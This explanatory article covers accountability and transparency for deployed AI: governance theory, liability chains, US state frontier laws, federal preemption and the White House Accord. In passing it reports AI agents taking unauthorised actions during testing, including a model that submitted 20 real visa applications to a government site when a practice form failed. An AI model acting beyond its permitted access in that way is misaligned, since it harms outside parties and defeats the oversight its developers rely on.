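# Transparency and accountability for deployed AI systems

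## What transparency and accountability mean

Transparency and accountability are two aims of AI governance, meaning the laws, company rules and institutions through which societies try to steer how AI is built and used. Transparency means that people outside an AI company can get true and usable information about a system and the organisation behind it. Accountability means that a person or organisation has to explain and justify its conduct to a body that can ask questions, judge the answers and impose consequences. Both ideas are older than AI. The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping, and Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), traces it to 1085, when William I of England made every property holder in his realm give a count of what they owned. Today, by contrast, citizens expect those who hold power over them to give the account. AI companies hold some of that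 power when banks, hospitals, employers and governments act on what the companies' systems produce.

Such a system is built around a model, a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. During training, an automatic procedure runs the model over large amounts of data and adjusts its numerical settings until its output improves. A large model has billions of these settings. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this process takes. Lawmakers use it as a rough proxy for a model's capability because a developer can count operations before anyone has tested the model. The US state laws on "frontier models" apply to general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion). An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a company's email, to carry out a task over many steps with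 little supervision.

A developer is the organisation that trains a model. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or offers it to customers, and one company can be both. Developers run evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. Many publish results for a new model in a system card, a document that also describes the model's limits and safeguards. An audit is an independent examination of a developer's claims, systems or practices against a stated standard.

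### A relation between an actor and a forum

The word "accountability" has become vague because politicians like using it. *Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens, 2010) cites a survey of bills before the US Congress between 2001 and 2006. In each two-year term, 50 to 70 bills had the word in their titles, and most of those hardly used it again.

Bovens's 2007 definition of accountability is narrow enough to check against a real case. An actor, which can be a person or an organisation, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a regulator, court, parliament or journalist. The process has three phases: the actor gives the forum information, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

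A bank might use a software firm's model to score loan applications and turn down a shopkeeper who has never missed a payment. The shopkeeper complains, and the financial regulator investigates. In the first phase, the bank tells the regulator which data went into the score, how it tested the model before using it, what cut-off it set and who chose that cut-off. Because something may have gone wrong, the regulator will want the bank's reasons as well as this information.

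In the second phase, the regulator questions the bank. It might ask why the score depends on how long someone has lived at an address, and whether anyone at the bank checked if this disadvantages people who recently moved to the country. If the regulator finds the answers inadequate, it can ask again before deciding whether the bank's conduct met the standard, which here might be a law against discrimination in lending. Consequences come next. The regulator could order the bank to reconsider the application, fine it, or make it stop using the model. Consequences can also be informal, such as bad publicity, and can come from outside the forum. An ombudsman (an official who investigates complaints from the public) often has no power to punish and leaves that to a parliament.

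Scholars disagree about whether the last phase belongs in the definition. Some would call the relation accountability once the actor has reported and the forum has debated and judged. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, since otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. He chose the looser word "consequences" partly because ombudsmen without formal powers still win redress, and partly because forums sometimes approve of an actor's conduct and reward it. The definition excludes several related practices. A page about responsible AI on the bank's website doesn't qualify, because it addresses nobody in particular and nobody can answer back. A rule that the bank must get a licence before it uses the model is a form of control, perhaps a useful one, but control includes orders and incentives that never require anyone to explain themselves. Consulting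 customers before the launch counts as participation rather than accountability.

The judging step also needs a standard, which makes the loan case harder. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) describes a credit-rating algorithm whose makers want to widen access to credit, make loan officers' decisions less arbitrary and reduce defaults. The algorithm may achieve all of this and still treat some people unfairly. Forums could reach different verdicts on the same facts depending on whether they judge intentions, results or the treatment of each applicant. Lechterman concludes that accountability can verify whether someone followed a norm but cannot supply the norm. He accepts, however, that recorded accounts help people work out better norms, and that some wrongs are clear enough to pursue without waiting for agreement.

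### A virtue and a mechanism

Much of the confusion about accountability comes from two uses of the word, which Bovens separates in his later article. As a virtue, accountability means that an organisation is open, fair and willing to answer for itself. As a mechanism, it is the arrangement between actor and forum described above. The first use is common in American debate, and the second in British, Australian, Canadian and continental European scholarship. The split dates back to a dispute in the 1930s and 1940s between two scholars of government, Carl Friedrich, who trusted officials' own sense of responsibility, and Herman Finer, who wanted arrangements for correcting and punishing officials, up to dismissal.

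AI companies' statements about accountability are mostly about accountability as a virtue, which a developer may well have if its staff are careful and candid. But if no outside body can compel the developer to answer, accountability as a mechanism is missing, and the company can stop being candid when it finds candour inconvenient. Bovens thinks the virtue and the mechanism need each other, since a forum cannot judge conduct without some notion of what good conduct is.

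Researchers at Utrecht, where Bovens works, study whether an arrangement qualifies as accountability, how it operates in practice, and what effect it has. One study looked at boards of oversight for Dutch public agencies. The agencies' directors gave the boards ample information and took their views seriously, so the arrangement did qualify as accountability, and it helped the agencies learn. It was a weak check on power because board members often came round to the agency's point of view. Bovens also reports a concern that some scholars call the accountability trap, in which organisations under frequent scrutiny get better at satisfying the scrutineers without getting better at their work. For example, a bank could learn to write excellent documentation for its models and keep making poor loan decisions.

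Researchers who study algorithms have adopted the mechanism view more or less unchanged. Wieringa (2020), in *What to account for when accounting for algorithms*, collected 242 English-language articles from 2008 to 2018, selected 93 core ones, and sorted their arguments under five points from Bovens: the actor, the forum, the relation between them, the content and criteria of the account, and the consequences. The review's definition of algorithmic accountability adds that the account covers every stage of the system's life, from design to use, and that several parties hold parts of it. In the loan case, the software firm knows what data it trained the model on, while only the bank knows how many customers have complained.

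Claudio Novelli, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi, in *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), start from answerability and name three conditions for it: recognition of the forum's authority, the forum's ability to interrogate, and limits on the actor's power. They also distinguish four goals an arrangement can serve: compliance, reporting, oversight and enforcement. This distinction is useful for assessing AI laws, since a law can provide well for reporting but barely provide for enforcement. The ethicist Johnson, of the University of Virginia, objects that the debate about algorithms dwells on their opacity. She treats accountability as a social practice made up of actors, forums and their shared beliefs and norms, so in her view making an algorithm transparent would solve only part of the problem.

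### Responsibility, liability and alignment

Moral responsibility concerns who deserves praise or blame. Lechterman describes a disagreement over whether accountability requires it. On one prominent philosophical view, people are accountable only for things they are also responsible for. Helen Nissenbaum, who wrote an early study of accountability and computers, held that a person can be accountable without being responsible, as when they must answer for what a subordinate, a pet or a machine did. Her view fits organisations better. The bank's directors still owe the regulator an explanation even if they acted in good faith and never saw the shopkeeper's file.

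Floridi and J.W. Sanders argued that an AI system could itself be accountable, since people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it, even though it lacks the intentions that blame requires. Bovens's definition suggests that the bank is accountable instead. Deleting the scoring model may be a sensible consequence, but the bank must still justify having used it.

Legal liability, in which a court makes a party pay for harm or repair it, is one possible consequence of accountability, but each can exist without the other. A bank can answer fully to a regulator without any case reaching court, and it can settle a lawsuit confidentially and pay the plaintiff without explaining anything. Alignment, the technical effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, concerns the system's behaviour, whereas accountability concerns the people who answer for it.

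Lechterman borrows a further distinction from the philosopher Jeremy Waldron that clears up many disputes about whether a company is "accountable". In agent accountability, someone with a delegated task answers to whoever delegated it. In forensic accountability, someone who may have done wrong answers to those who can demand an account of the harm. The World Bank answers closely to the governments that authorise it and hardly at all to the people its projects affect, so its defenders and critics can both be right. Likewise, the software firm in the loan case may fully satisfy its contract with the bank and owe the shopkeeper nothing under that contract.

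### What transparency covers

A demand for transparency is incomplete until it specifies what the company should show, to whom, and for what purpose.

A company can be open about its model, the deployed product and the organisation itself. Openness about the model can cover its training data, how the developer trained it, its evaluation results, or its numerical settings, which some developers let anyone download. The deployed product also depends on the instructions, filters and tools used with the model. A bank, for example, can use the same model with a strict or lenient cut-off, and with or without an employee who reviews refusals. Test results for the model alone therefore reveal little about the product. Outsiders may also want to know about the organisation, including who approved a release, what internal tests found beforehand and which warnings staff raised. A frontier safety framework,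 in which a developer publishes its rules for assessing and limiting severe risks, is a form of openness about the organisation. A developer can let anyone download its model without disclosing how it decided that the release was safe.

Kemper and Kolkman (2019) argue in *Transparent to whom* that algorithmic accountability requires a critical audience. Someone has to be able to read the material and have a reason to challenge it. The shopkeeper needs the main grounds for the refusal and a way to contest them. The regulator needs refusal rates for different groups of applicants, and an outside researcher would probably ask for access to the model to run their own tests. Giving the shopkeeper the regulator's data would count as disclosure, but it would not help.

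Lechterman, citing the computer scientist Joshua Kroll, notes that openness is sometimes undesirable because it can expose personal data, trade secrets or national security information. These risks are good reasons to limit who sees the information, but much weaker reasons to withhold it from everyone, since a regulator can read a confidential file.

### Why AI systems are hard to see into

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in algorithms. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or state. The second is a lack of expertise. Reading code and statistics is a specialist skill, so most people may not understand the material even when it is available. The third is the complexity of the models themselves, which combine so many variables in such complicated ways that their calculations do not match any reasoning a person would give.

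Mandatory disclosure addresses secrecy, and training or experts who act on the public's behalf address lack of expertise, but neither remedy does much about complexity. Real cases tend to involve a mix of these three problems. In 2016 a civil society organisation revealed that American judges were using a biased tool in sentencing. The judges did not understand its criteria, at least partly because the method was proprietary. Lechterman recounts that when Reddit published the code of its content-moderation algorithm, prominent computer scientists could not agree on how to interpret it. In deep learning, the method behind today's most capable models, training produces a model's settings automatically, and Lechterman thinks their meaning may be close to unknowable.

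Such a model lacks explainability, the possibility of giving reasons for an output that a person can follow. Interpretability research tries to provide it by studying the model's internal workings. Explainability is different from accountability, though people often treat them as the same. In the loan case, even if nobody can explain the score, the regulator can still hold the bank to account for choosing an inscrutable model for a decision that needs reasons. And a simple points formula that anyone can follow doesn't help the shopkeeper if there is nobody to appeal to. Some researchers would forbid inscrutable models in high-stakes public decisions. Lechterman lists other ways to support an account when explanation fails, including thorough record-keeping, a clear division of duties during development, and software checks that a program does what its specification requires.

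Companies can also use complexity as an excuse. In *Algorithmic Agnotology*, a 2026 talk (agnotology is the study of how ignorance comes about), the sociologist Alondra Nelson charged that the AI industry's public statements blur the difference between what nobody can know about these systems and what companies know but withhold. There is also a middle category of things a company could find out if it spent the money and attention. If the bank tells the regulator that it "cannot say" why the shopkeeper scored badly, or that its system is a "black box", it may mean any of three things. It may mean that no one can translate the calculation into human reasons. It may mean that the bank could rerun the application with a different address to see whether the score changes, but has not bothered to. Or the bank may have done this and prefer to keep the result to itself.

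Nelson's charge includes a claim about intent, which outsiders can seldom prove, and developers really do not understand much of what happens inside their models. The practical part of her argument does not depend on that claim. When developers tell a forum "we don't know", it can ask what it would take to find out and whether anyone has tried.

### From disclosure to consequences

Fox (2007), in *The Uncertain Relationship between Transparency and Accountability*, found weaker evidence than one might expect for the usual argument for transparency, that exposure makes powerful institutions behave well. To identify where exposure fails to have this effect, Fox divided both transparency and accountability into two kinds. Transparency is clear when it gives access to reliable information about how an institution behaves, including its decisions, its results, and who is responsible for what.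 It is opaque when the information released does not show how the institution behaves, is disclosed only nominally, or proves unreliable. Accountability is soft when an institution has to justify its decisions, and hard when it can also face sanctions.

Neither step is automatic, as Fox's example of American farm subsidies shows. The data were officially public, but this was opaque transparency at first, because a watchdog group had to invest heavily before anyone could use them. The group's work turned it into clear transparency and got impressive press coverage, but government payments to large agribusiness corporations then went up. Fox notes that exposure works through shame, so it may not affect those who feel none.

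A system card can be clear or opaque in Fox's sense. It is clear if it reports which tests the developer ran, under what conditions, and which results counted against release. Forty pages of benchmark scores that don't explain how the company decided to release the system would be opaque, even if the scores were accurate. Even a clear card produces soft accountability at best, unless some body can act on what it reports.

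Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford took this criticism further for algorithms in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), which lists ten limits of the transparency ideal. Several bear directly on AI companies. Transparency can reveal a problem to people who have no power to change anything. A company can bury the telling detail in a mass of other material. People can see the parts of a system without understanding how it behaves, which often requires interacting with it. Systems also change, so a disclosure may describe a version no longer in use. Ananny and Crawford propose looking across a system, at the people and institutions around the code as well as the code itself. *Algorithmic Accountability als Lösung*, a German sociology paper, describes a debate whose participants increasingly abandon the transparency ideal and treat accountability as the broader and more fitting aim.

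Transparency still matters for accountability because a forum cannot question conduct it has never heard of. This is why Bovens calls open government and freedom of information very important prerequisites of accountability, though he denies that they amount to it. In *Does more transparency improve accountability?*, an answer from the U4 Anti-Corruption Helpdesk, Zúñiga (2018) also finds from empirical studies that transparency is a precondition in some cases, and that the link between the two depends on how far they were designed to support each other. Disclosure also puts a company's statements in writing. If the bank has published a promise that an employee reviews every refusal, the shopkeeper's lawyer can check whether the bank kept it.

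These criticisms are therefore more about how disclosure is designed than whether it is needed. Somebody has to produce some of the information the regulator wants, since the bank may never have compared refusal rates between neighbourhoods. For this reason, Fox thinks most highly of public and civil-society agencies that can investigate and produce new information, as well as reveal what an institution already has on file.

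## Establishing who owes an account, and to whom

A forum must first identify whom to question. This is harder for an AI system than for most products because one group of organisations builds it, another deploys it, and a person it harms may have heard of only one of them.

The loan case involves at least five parties. A credit bureau, the data supplier, sells payment records to the software firm. The software firm, as developer, picks the records and builds the scoring model. The bank, as deployer, sets the cut-off and decides which refusals an employee reviews. The loan officer who reads the score and sends the letter is the user. The shopkeeper, who never touches the system, is the affected person. Many real chains are longer. A cloud company may rent out the computers, contractors may label the training data, and another firm may sit between developer and deployer, building a product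 on a model it bought.

A regulator can work backwards from the refusal, asking what each party decided and what it could have found out. Suppose the model gives lower scores to people who moved recently, because the bureau opens a new file at every change of address and drops the old payments. The bureau knew about the gap. The software firm could have found it by comparing the same people's scores before and after a move. The bank could have noticed the pattern in its own refusals and sent those cases to an employee. The loan officer, whose name is on the letter, has the least to explain, having seen only a single number with no way to check how it was produced.

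A developer's duties can also pass to another company. Under EU AI Act rules that have yet to take effect, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, such as one for credit scoring, or substantially modifies it takes over the duties of the "provider", the Act's word for a developer. European Commission guidelines set a similar rule for general-purpose models. As a rule of thumb, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version if its own training uses more than a third of the original compute. For a model trained with 2×10^26 operations, that is about 7×10^25, far more than a bank would use.

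Some affected people are outside the chain altogether. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 incidents, disclosed by four developers between July and October 2026, in which agents took unauthorised actions during training or testing. About half reached an outside party, such as an Australian government health portal or the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The executive has a commercial interest in the subject, but it is true that a victim who isn't a customer has no contract to invoke and may not know which developer to ask.

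### The problem of many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson gave the name "many hands" to the difficulty citizens have in identifying who is responsible for a government decision when so many officials contribute to it. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Her main case was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, at least three of whom died. The code contained errors, and the manufacturer had removed the hardware locks that protected patients on earlier machines. The manufacturer also told hospitals that an overdose was impossible, and operators had got used to dismissing unexplained error messages. It took several of these failures together to cause the harm, so each party could blame another.

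Nissenbaum replies that people mistake the lack of a single culprit for the lack of any culprit. Several parties had fallen short of reasonable care, and each could answer for its own share. She describes three further barriers to accountability. Programmers treat bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them in their licences.

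A. Feder Cooper, Emanuel Moss, Benjamin Laufer and Nissenbaum revisited these barriers in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) and found that machine learning had strengthened all of them. Developers now assemble systems from datasets that others collected, free toolkits and models trained elsewhere, and the combination may cause a fault even when every part works as described. The excuse about bugs has changed too. People expect a statistical model to be wrong some of the time, so the software firm can call the shopkeeper's refusal an ordinary error within the agreed rate. The bank can add that it bought a tested product, and the bureau can say that it never sold its records for this purpose, and all three may be telling the truth.

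Anthropic's 2026 testing incidents are a recent example in which the developer, its evaluation partner and a piece of software all played a part. The company attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures and to the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. According to TechRadar, the test machines had a live internet connection because Anthropic and the partner had misunderstood each other, while the models' instructions described an offline simulation.

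Bovens lists four ways for a forum to handle the problem of many hands. It can hold the organisation as a whole to account, make the person at the top answer for everyone below, treat every member as answerable for the whole, or examine each person's own part. Regulators usually choose the organisation, which has records and money and still exists after its staff have left. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, took this approach in October 2026 to AI agents that break into websites. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) quotes him as saying, "If your product does that, you are responsible." Clayton also rejected the idea that an agent's autonomy absolves its developer.

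That deals with blaming the computer, but it helps less when a bank has combined one company's model with another's data and set its own cut-off, since all three could say that the product belongs to somebody else. In that case, the most workable starting point is the organisation that deals directly with the affected person. The shopkeeper can find the bank, and the bank has contracts with everyone upstream, so making the bank answer gives it a reason to demand answers from them. It can do so only if the contracts entitle it to the information. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, advises businesses that use frontier models to review their contracts with developers for safety and reporting obligations.

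### What each institution can demand

Bovens also describes the opposite difficulty, the "problem of many eyes", in which an organisation answers to several forums, each with its own questions and standards. A frontier developer faces at least a dozen kinds of forum, few of which can take the developer through all three phases of accountability, from information to consequences.

| Institution | Power | Main limit |
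|---|---|---|
| Company board or safety committee | Requires reports from executives, can delay a release or dismiss managers | Belongs to the company it checks and rarely publishes what it learns |
| California Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | The office receives incident reports and risk summaries; the attorney general can sue | The public cannot request the incident reports |
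| New York Department of Financial Services | Receives developers' reports, writes rules and enforces them | The law takes effect only on January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois Emergency Management Agency and attorney general | Receive incident reports and can obtain audit reports; the attorney general can seek penalties | Framework and audit duties begin in 2028 |
| EU AI Office | Requests documents, evaluates general-purpose models and can seek changes, with fines from the Commission | Concentrates on models, leaving most products built on them to others |
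| National authorities in the EU | Inspect AI systems on their markets and can order withdrawal | Staff and skills differ from country to country |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests models and publishes research | Depends on developers for access |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Tests models and helps to develop standards | Depends on voluntary agreements |
| Courts | Order documents and testimony, award damages | Someone must sue, usually after the harm |
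| Legislatures | Summon witnesses, demand documents, pass laws | Depend on a majority's interest and time |
| Standards bodies | Define what a sound test or audit involves | Cannot make anyone comply |
| Press | Investigates and publishes | Cannot compel an answer |

Boards are closest to the decisions. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for instance, can delay a model's release. But the Dutch oversight boards described earlier drifted towards the views of the agencies they watched. Company directors have stronger reasons to do the same, because they owe their legal duties to the company. Outsiders could at least ask better questions if they knew how a board oversees AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that in 2025 an advisory committee recommended that the US Securities and Exchange Commission require listed companies to disclose this.

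The state agencies have legal powers, but what they learn does not automatically reach the public. In California, large frontier developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, according to the California Legislature's digest of Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the state's frontier AI law. This includes models not yet available outside the company. According to the same digest, SB 53 exempts reports of critical safety incidents from California's Public Records Act, so journalists cannot obtain them under that act. The office must instead publish annual anonymised summaries, starting by January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

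The first version of New York's RAISE Act gave the attorney general access to developers' unredacted safety plans. The final version instead sends reports to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's authority to make and enforce rules as broad. The department also supervises banks, so if a New York bank used a frontier model to decide loans, the department could question both the bank and the model's developer. This arrangement is unusual and would make it harder for either company to blame the other.

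These laws give affected people little direct power. None of the three states lets private individuals sue over the main safety duties, according to a comparison published by Mondaq. A victim therefore has to persuade an attorney general to act or find a claim under another law.

The British and American institutes have staff who can test frontier models, but they cannot require developers to give them access. The American institute is a center within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a separate, voluntary arrangement for government scrutiny of frontier models before release, under which the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered. The EU AI Office comes closest to having both a mandate to evaluate models and the power to compel developers to cooperate. It has been able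 to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2026.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes the law as letting companies choose their own risk practices while government bodies check their claims. It concludes that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. The expertise this requires is scarce. One of the report's contributors has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another Anthropic and a third OpenAI, so the regulator is recruiting from the same small group as the companies it oversees.

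Congress could become a more demanding forum in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, and that more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus to assess the causes of AI incidents. Unlike a confidential filing to a state office, a hearing can force an executive to explain a decision in public. But hearings tend to follow the news, whereas a regulator can ask the same question every year.

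### Which developers the laws cover

The three state laws apply the same two tests, one for compute and one for revenue. A company is a frontier developer only if it crosses a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Heavier duties apply to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Mondaq reads the laws as covering any developer whose models people in those states can use, largely regardless of where the developer is located.

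The EU AI Act sets its threshold at a tenth of that compute and has no revenue test. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", meaning possible large-scale harm across the EU, and it adds duties to those that apply to all general-purpose models. Three hypothetical developers, each offering a general-purpose model in all these places, illustrate how much the tests differ.

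| Developer | Training compute | Annual revenue | State laws | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2×10^26 | $600 million | Large frontier developer | Presumed systemic risk, at 20 times the threshold |
| B | 5×10^25 | $30 billion | Not covered | Presumed systemic risk, at 5 times the threshold |
| C | 3×10^26 | $50 million | Frontier developer, but not a large one | Presumed systemic risk, at 30 times the threshold |

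A owes the fullest account. It must publish a frontier safety framework, and in Illinois it will also face an annual audit from 2028. C only has to publish a transparency report before it releases a model and report critical safety incidents in California and Illinois. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* confirms that all frontier developers must publish the transparency report. C needs no framework or Illinois audit, even though its model took 50% more compute than A's. If compute is any indication of danger, the states require less disclosure about the more dangerous model. The revenue test is a sensible way to spare small companies the cost of compliance, but it has no connection to risk. C would lose its exemption if a large company bought it, because the parent's revenue would then count.

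B earns fifty times as much as A but has no duties under any of the three laws, because its model used half the compute needed to trigger them. It still has to obey ordinary law on fraud, discrimination and consumer protection. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning towards the total, so B would cross the threshold if it put more than another 5×10^25 operations into the same model. But a developer that gets similar capability from less compute could stay below the threshold indefinitely.

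In the EU, B could try to show that its model lacks the capabilities presumed of models above the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it finds those capabilities there. California relies on annual reviews of its definitions, which its Department of Technology must begin by January 2027. The number of covered models will grow even if the definitions don't change. Mondaq cites analysts who project about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

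### States, Congress and preemption

California's law has applied since January 2026, New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's was signed in July 2026. The states have legislated where Congress has not, and companies have begun to treat their laws as the national standard. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and published a governance framework designed to match all three laws. Whether this arrangement lasts depends on preemption, the rule that a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law.

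Congress has so far declined to preempt state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on those laws from a budget bill. The Trump administration then tried to restrain the states without a statute. Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comment on a proposed statement that federal rules already override state laws such as Colorado's where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers these moves and reports the argument of Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority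 to preempt state law.

The administration has had some influence anyway. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a milder law based on notices, before any court had ruled on suits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. In Utah, a frontier AI bill by the Republican Doug Fiefia passed a House committee without dissent. It died in the state Senate after the White House sent a letter calling it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

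In Congress, attention has centred on two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered their June 2026 draft. A narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), followed on July 23. It uses the states' threshold of 10^26 operations and would create federal duties on transparency, independent audits and incident reporting. Section 9(b) would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in those areas, but states could still protect minors and regulate users and deployers, such as the bank in the loan case.

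On November 19, after the midterm elections, Trahan published an outline that turns this into "floor preemption", in which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. By early December she had not released the full text, and Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. The bill will lapse when the new Congress convenes in January unless its sponsors reintroduce it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that, at a debate on December 1, Butler did not expect a bill to become law within a year, and Fiefia was not confident that one would.

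Supporters of one national rule point out that developers release the same model everywhere. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, warned at the debate that states may define AI products differently or impose conflicting duties. Some online safety laws, for example, require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. Large companies can pay lawyers to sort this out, but Schruers expects some smaller services to withdraw from states with difficult rules. Obernolte makes a similar argument for the FRONTIER Act, saying that developers need clear rules that are consistent across the country. Severe risks from AI also cross state lines, and Fiefia himself would leave catastrophic risks to the federal government.

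CCIA's chief economist estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. The figure is therefore mainly a forecast of economic growth and provides little information about compliance costs.

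Supporters of state action answer that the realistic alternative to state law has been no law. States can try different approaches, and Congress can copy what works. Ziosi similarly argues that California's experience can supply evidence for federal policy. States can also move faster. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the proposed three-year freeze, and Fiefia, who signed it, said in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Butler does not object to a national standard, but he wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and would let courts deal with any remaining direct conflicts.

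The claim that state laws form a costly patchwork is currently weak for frontier developers. New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and the Mondaq comparison recommends that companies run a single compliance programme for all three states. The claim is stronger for other state AI laws, of which CCIA counted 131 enacted in 2025 alone. It would also be stronger for frontier developers if more states passed their own frontier laws.

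A federal floor would protect Illinois's audits if federal audits were weaker, but it would not give Schruers the uniformity he wants. Someone would also have to decide which law protects more when one state requires faster reports and another requires stricter audits. What would replace the state forums matters more for accountability. If Congress removed developers' duties to the states without giving a federal body equal power to question them, developers would be less accountable overall.

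### The White House Accord and the Clayton task force

For now, the administration relies on companies' promises. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. Each company agreed to set up internal controls that monitor its models and prevent them from entering systems without permission. An internal team would check those controls, an independent external auditor would assess them, and an independent board committee would receive reports from both. Trump called the commitments "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation.

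The Accord creates forums inside each company and gives them something to examine, but it sets no penalty for a company that ignores them. It says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into law. The Accord also refers to companies that deploy frontier models, but only the six signatories have made commitments, so a bank that uses such a model has no duty under it. Crowell & Moring warn that the signatories' plan to meet regularly and set standards may raise antitrust concerns because they are competitors, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

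On December 3 the administration met the signatories and announced dates. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they also "aim" to have the board committee meet by the January date. The dates at least let outsiders check whether a company did what it promised. If it didn't, the FTC might treat a false public claim as deceptive, a power it had long before the Accord.

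Clayton leads the Super Intelligence Force, which is supposed to follow this up. Trump announced it on October 4, with the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, among its leaders, and it first met on October 15. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* lists its three committees, which cover incident reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement and responsibility. Clayton said the FTC or the Justice Department would handle enforcement against any wrongdoing, so the task force can coordinate but does not punish anyone itself. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that the Justice Department has since announced a separate task force, which will organise the department's AI cases and absorb the work of the AI task force that the attorney general announced in January 2026.

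During a trial run, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Between May and August 2026, Anthropic's models filed 20 incomplete visa applications in this way. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. The task force then announced that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, but the guidance that NIST and two security agencies soon published is voluntary.

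Trahan objects that the task force lacks a lasting strategy backed by congressional authority. It has until February 2027, 120 days in all, to report to the president. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter includes considering whether the law should require developers to notify the government of security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards. The task force can recommend such a requirement, but a general one would probably need an act of Congress.

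## Publishing safety information about a model

Most of what outsiders know about a frontier model comes from documents its developer writes. Large developers publish a frontier safety framework, which sets out their rules for severe risks, and a system card for each new model. Some laws also require a summary of the training data, or a notice when the developer changes its rules. Companies started much of this voluntarily, and lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and the EU have since made parts of it compulsory.

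### Trust but verify

California adopted a disclosure law, SB 53, after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Newsom also convened a working group, which reported in June 2025, and SB 53 puts its recommendations into law. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047, with a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

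The working group's idea was "trust but verify", meaning that companies choose their own safety practices and government bodies check their claims. Scott Singer and colleagues explain the reasoning in the Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53. AI changes so fast that lawmakers who prescribe particular safety practices now may entrench the wrong ones, but if they wait for better evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. Companies have much of the expertise, and the evidence they disclose builds a record for later, more specific rules.

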